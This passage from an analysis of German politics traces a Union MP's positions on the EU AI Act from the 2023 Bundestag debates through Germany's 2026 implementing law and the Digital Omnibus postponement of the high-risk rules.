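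The Greens, now in opposition, had meanwhile sent the government a list of questions about how it had set up the ministry and what its priorities were. The government's reply, *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), is dated 7 May 2026, a little over four years after the previous government answered the Union's 62 questions.

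## The EU AI Act, from negotiation to German implementation, 2022 to 2026

Brandl spoke about the AI Act in the Bundestag on 13 October 2023, when the law was in trilogue, the closing negotiations between the European Commission, the Council and the European Parliament. He wanted politicians to spend less effort on regulating AI and more on getting companies to develop it in Europe. His parliamentary group had argued similarly in two motions. The group has been in government since May 2025 and has had to implement the law.

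### Brandl's speech of October 2023

The Bundestag's summary of the debate, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), quotes only Ronja Kemmer for the Union. Its full record, *Stenografischer Bericht, 129. Sitzung* (2023), shows that Brandl also spoke, second to last.

He began by describing the interns in his office. A year earlier they had mainly used Google, and now they typed his assignments straight into ChatGPT. He had wondered whether to scold them, since they were there to learn to write. He decided to praise them instead, because he thought people who mastered such tools would do better in the labour market. He predicted that in a few years every job advertisement would ask for these skills, as advertisements now ask for Word or Excel.

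He said that 73% of large language models came from the United States, 15% from China and 12% from the rest of the world, including Europe. He thought the real question was how to get more AI developed in Europe, rather than how to regulate those 12% as perfectly as possible. Regulation could help with that, he said, but not the kind being negotiated in Brussels. German AI companies did not know whether the law would apply to them, how much work it would cause or what they risked if they missed a requirement. He read out a statement from Aleph Alpha, a language model developer in Heidelberg, that uncertainty was making many firms hold back on innovation.

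The percentages come from a feasibility study for LEAM, a proposed German computing centre for large AI models, and are shares of models rather than of users or revenue. They support Brandl's argument less than he suggested, because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU and so regulates American models as well as European ones. His point about uncertainty is stronger, because small firms have fewer lawyers to deal with it. Aleph Alpha had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but it was also well placed to know what firms like it feared.

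Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP interrupted to ask whether Brandl had talked to Ursula von der Leyen, the CDU politician whose Commission had drafted the law. Brandl answered that his Union colleagues in the European Parliament agreed with him but had to make compromises. Tabea Rößner of the Greens called out that they had voted for the Parliament's version.

Brandl preferred to talk about the German government. He complained that Wissing, the digital minister, had quite sensible views but no say, and that the ministers who did have a say, Justice Minister Marco Buschmann and Economics Minister Robert Habeck, kept quiet. He asked Habeck, who was in the chamber, to make a formal statement on how Germany would handle the coming industrial revolution.

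He also claimed, wrongly, that the debate had revealed nothing about the government's position. Michael Theurer, a state secretary in Wissing's ministry, had already said the government wanted only self-regulation for foundation models. Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, had added that this self-regulation should be binding and that the risk-based rules should apply to the uses of AI.

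### The Union's two motions

The Union had tabled its first motion on the AI Act in September 2022, with a title calling for room for innovation and competitiveness. It wanted the government to give the Council negotiations the highest priority. The second motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), dates from 4 July 2023 and was the one under debate in October. Merz and Dobrindt signed it for the group.

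In the second motion, the group again blamed disagreement within the Ampel for Germany's weakness in Brussels. The BMDV was supposed to negotiate, although two other ministries led on the law. When the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, Germany agreed but attached a statement reserving the right to seek further changes. Some members of the group had written to Wissing twice with their own proposals.

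The government's answers to the Left Party in August 2023 support part of this complaint. The Bundesregierung (2023) wrote that it had not yet agreed whether developers should disclose their use of copyrighted training data, and that it was still examining what to require of generative AI, although it had decided against treating all such systems as high-risk. The trilogue had begun in June, so the government was late. It is unclear whether an earlier decision would have changed much, since Germany was one of 27 member states in the Council.

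The group also repeated the warning about dependence on foreign foundation models from its position paper of the same day, and argued that broad rules would make that dependence worse. However, the AI Act was not yet in force, so it could not have caused the American lead. At most, the prospect of it could have put off investors, as Aleph Alpha said it had.

The group did not want to abandon the law. It welcomed several of the European Parliament's changes, including more attention to existing rules in individual industries and an easier route to market from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision. Its many demands included wider exemptions for research, leaner documentation and easier use of personal data for developing AI. It also wanted to keep software that merely helps pupils learn out of the high-risk category.

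### How the other parties replied

SPD speakers criticised the motion as both wrong and superfluous. Parsa Marvi objected to the wider research exemption, pointing out that OpenAI had also started as a non-profit research organisation and now dominated the market. He also criticised the Union for wanting to remove copyright and environmental rules. Armand Zorn said the motion offered no proposal on generative AI, although it made demands concerning foundation models. Holger Becker said the Union agreed with the coalition on so many points that its talk of Germany being on the sidelines made no sense.

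Theurer said some of the Union's points were guiding the government in the negotiations. The coalition speakers before him had attacked the Union's motion, so Nadine Schön of the CDU seized on his remark. His remark was better evidence of disunity in the Ampel than anything Brandl said that morning.

Rößner called demands for deregulation anachronistic and argued that common rules give companies the legal certainty they want. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which AI had helped to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brantner pointed out that the motion contradicted itself, since the Union opposed a large European authority but also wanted every member state to interpret the law in the same way. The objection is a good one, because without a strong central authority, uniform enforcement depends on 27 countries agreeing among themselves.

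Funke-Kaiser came close to the Union's view, saying that large technology companies could easily absorb heavy regulation but small AI firms would suffer most from it. He responded to the motion by saying that the government was already working for simple, practical rules. Petra Sitte of the Left Party objected instead that the draft gave big companies loopholes, because they could judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. She also thought it put too much of the burden on schools, public offices and charities that used those companies' models. She agreed with the Union that the government was hiding its position.

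### Five demands and the final Act

The EU adopted the law in 2024. The final text, the Europäisches Parlament's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), partly meets the group's main demands.

| Demand of July 2023 | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of AI centred on machine learning | Article 3(1) covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs; recital 12 includes logic- and knowledge-based methods | Partly met |
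| Documentation duties only for very large developers of foundation models | Article 53 requires documentation from nearly all developers; Articles 51 and 55 add duties for the most powerful models | Partly met |
| No copyright duties for foundation models | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Rejected |
| No separate fundamental rights assessment | Article 27 requires one from public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems | Rejected |
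| No environmental criterion for high risk | Article 6 refers to health, safety and fundamental rights | Met |

The group wanted a narrow definition so that the law would not cover ordinary software. Recital 12 largely achieves this by excluding systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as a program that adds up a tax bill. An expert system that draws conclusions from encoded medical knowledge can still fall under the law, even if it has never learned from data.

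For foundation models, the group had taken the Digital Services Act as a model. That law on online platforms places its strictest duties on a list of very large companies. The AI Act similarly reserves its strictest rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Brantner told the digital committee in December 2023 that, according to the government's information, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above the threshold. Both are American, so the strictest rules did not initially apply to European developers, much as the Union had hoped. But the group failed to get its way on smaller models, which it wanted to face only the rules for ordinary AI. Article 53 exempts only open-source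 models without systemic risk from the documentation duties.

The group's clearest defeat was on copyright. It thought the subject belonged in the EU's copyright directive and feared regulating it twice. The Act does not change copyright law, but it requires developers to have a policy for complying with it and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties also apply to open-source models. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry told the committee that this transparency at least enables authors to use the rights they already have.

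The group got more of what it wanted on fundamental rights than the table suggests. The European Parliament had wanted an assessment from nearly everyone who uses a high-risk system. Article 27 limits it mainly to public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The final Act also meets the group's fallback demand by dropping a six-week consultation and fitting the assessment together with the one that data protection law requires.

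The Parliament had added the environmental criterion, which the Council had never included, so the Union group's one complete success was a return to the earlier text. Many governments and companies wanted similar changes, and the group can therefore hardly take credit for the results.

### Brandl and the December 2023 deal

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. Five days later the Bundestag's digital committee questioned the government about it, as the *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) records. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU called the deal the "worst of both worlds", because it allowed some biometric surveillance and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy.

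Brandl asked mostly about procedure, beginning with who had negotiated for Germany. Brantner explained that Spain, which held the Council presidency, had negotiated for all the member states under a mandate they had agreed beforehand. He then asked which ministry had written a joint paper by Germany, France and Italy on foundation models, and how the government had made sure that the paper influenced the talks. Meyer-Cabri said the whole government had agreed on the paper and sent it to the presidency.

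Brandl said that, as he understood it, most of the paper had clearly not made it into the deal. Brantner disagreed and said the paper had made a very noticeable difference compared with the Parliament's and the Council's starting positions. Both had a point. The government had wanted binding self-regulation for these models, and the Act contains legal duties instead. But developers can use codes of practice to show that they comply, and Meyer-Cabri said the initiative had left part of the field less regulated than the Parliament had planned. The paper Brandl was comparing the deal with was also softer on the largest developers than his own group's motion, which had accepted legal documentation duties for them.

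Wissing came to the committee later that afternoon. Brandl told the minister that he found his public position on the AI Act "sehr sympathisch" ("very appealing") and agreed with it, but did not have the impression that it had played any part in the negotiations. Wissing said that AI needed clever regulation and that Europe should not become the most strictly regulated market. He rejected the criticism, saying that he had represented the government on AI at the G7 and had proposed the group's code of conduct for AI developers there.

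Nobody in the room had the complete text of the law yet, so Brandl was reacting to the ministries' description of the outcome. He mainly repeated his complaint that nobody in the government was clearly in charge of digital policy.

### The risks he names

In the October speech and the December committee meeting, the dangers Brandl described were economic. He told the Bundestag that Europe was losing ground in AI month by month and had no large language model with a substantial share of the world market. He also said that legal uncertainty made firms reluctant to invest. He expected AI to change work in many industries, but presented this as a reason to learn the tools.

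He does not mention loss of control over AI systems or catastrophic misuse, such as help with building biological weapons, in either text. Both texts come from brief appearances about one law, so the omission does not show that he thinks these risks are unimportant.

Others did raise the larger dangers in October. Theurer cited Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could mean the end of humanity, though he added that there was no need to go that far. Rößner cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. Several of Brandl's colleagues were impatient with this. Kemmer called out that even the FDP was only negative, and Jarzombek complained that only "Dystopen" ("dystopians") were speaking. In the July motion, the group treated foundation models mainly as a question of competitiveness, paperwork and copyright. Recital 110 of the final Act goes further and includes help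 with chemical and biological weapons and problems of human control among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must deal with.

### Supervision in Germany

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, but each country has to decide who enforces it. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), Kemmer had already asked the government on 8 November 2023 who would supervise AI in Germany and whether one body would both monitor the market and handle the approval of testing organisations. In December, Jarzombek asked whether the government would stick to the EU's minimum or add stricter national rules. The government had no answer yet to either question.

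The digital committee held a hearing on national implementation on 15 May 2024, the same day as the research committee's hearing on AI funding. The experts received 18 questions, including one on how Germany could use its leeway to strengthen workers' rights. Robert Kilian (2024), answering for the KI Bundesverband, described the AI Act as essentially a product safety law that applies across all industries. That description supports a narrow implementation, because authorities that already check machines or medical devices could take on much of the work.

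Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Ampel broke up in November 2024 without having passed an implementing law, and the February election caused further delay. The new government took ten months after entering office to produce the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 9 March 2026. The Union, which had criticised the Ampel for years over delays on AI, was therefore responsible for a good part of the delay on this law.

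In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, delivered when the Bundestag debated the bill on 20 March, Wildberger (2026) described a young founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20% more efficient. Her first customer was in the United States because, he said, the legal framework there was faster and implementation simpler. Brandl could have used the same story in 2023. It is an odd argument for this bill, though, because a German law on supervision does not change the European rules.

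The Bundestag's digital committee delivered its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), on 10 June. The Bundestag passed the law the next evening with the votes of the Union and the SPD, as heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reported. The opposition and civil society groups criticised the law for weak protection of fundamental rights and muddled federal responsibilities. The law, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, on 19 June.

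The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central market surveillance authority. In opposition, the Union had warned against dividing supervision as Germany had done with data protection, where the states have their own authorities. Brantner had pointed out in 2023 that Union-led governments were responsible for that arrangement. The new law divides supervision less than that but does not fully centralise it. According to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the Bundesnetzagentur works in a network with other authorities. It also has a coordination centre, which eco (2026) criticised because it cannot give the other authorities instructions. If two authorities interpret the same rule differently, the centre can only try to get them to agree.

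eco did welcome the fact that Germany had implemented the EU rules one to one, without adding to them. This answers Jarzombek's question of December 2023 in the way the Union would have wanted. The group's support for the law is not a personal statement by Brandl, who had handed over the digital brief a year earlier.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

Weeks after the German vote, the EU amended the AI Act. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Without the amendment, the first of these duties would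 have taken effect on 2 August 2026.

The Union's July 2023 motion had asked for lighter and clearer duties, not a postponement. A delay does not make the duties lighter or clearer, but it gives companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to write the technical standards that will set out what compliance involves. According to a Bundestag paper, the Commission also pointed to a service desk and a central website that explain the rules. These could help with Brandl's 2023 complaint that firms did not know whether the law applied to them. The group had asked for something more ambitious, a single EU portal in several languages where a company could complete all the formalities for doing business in another member state.
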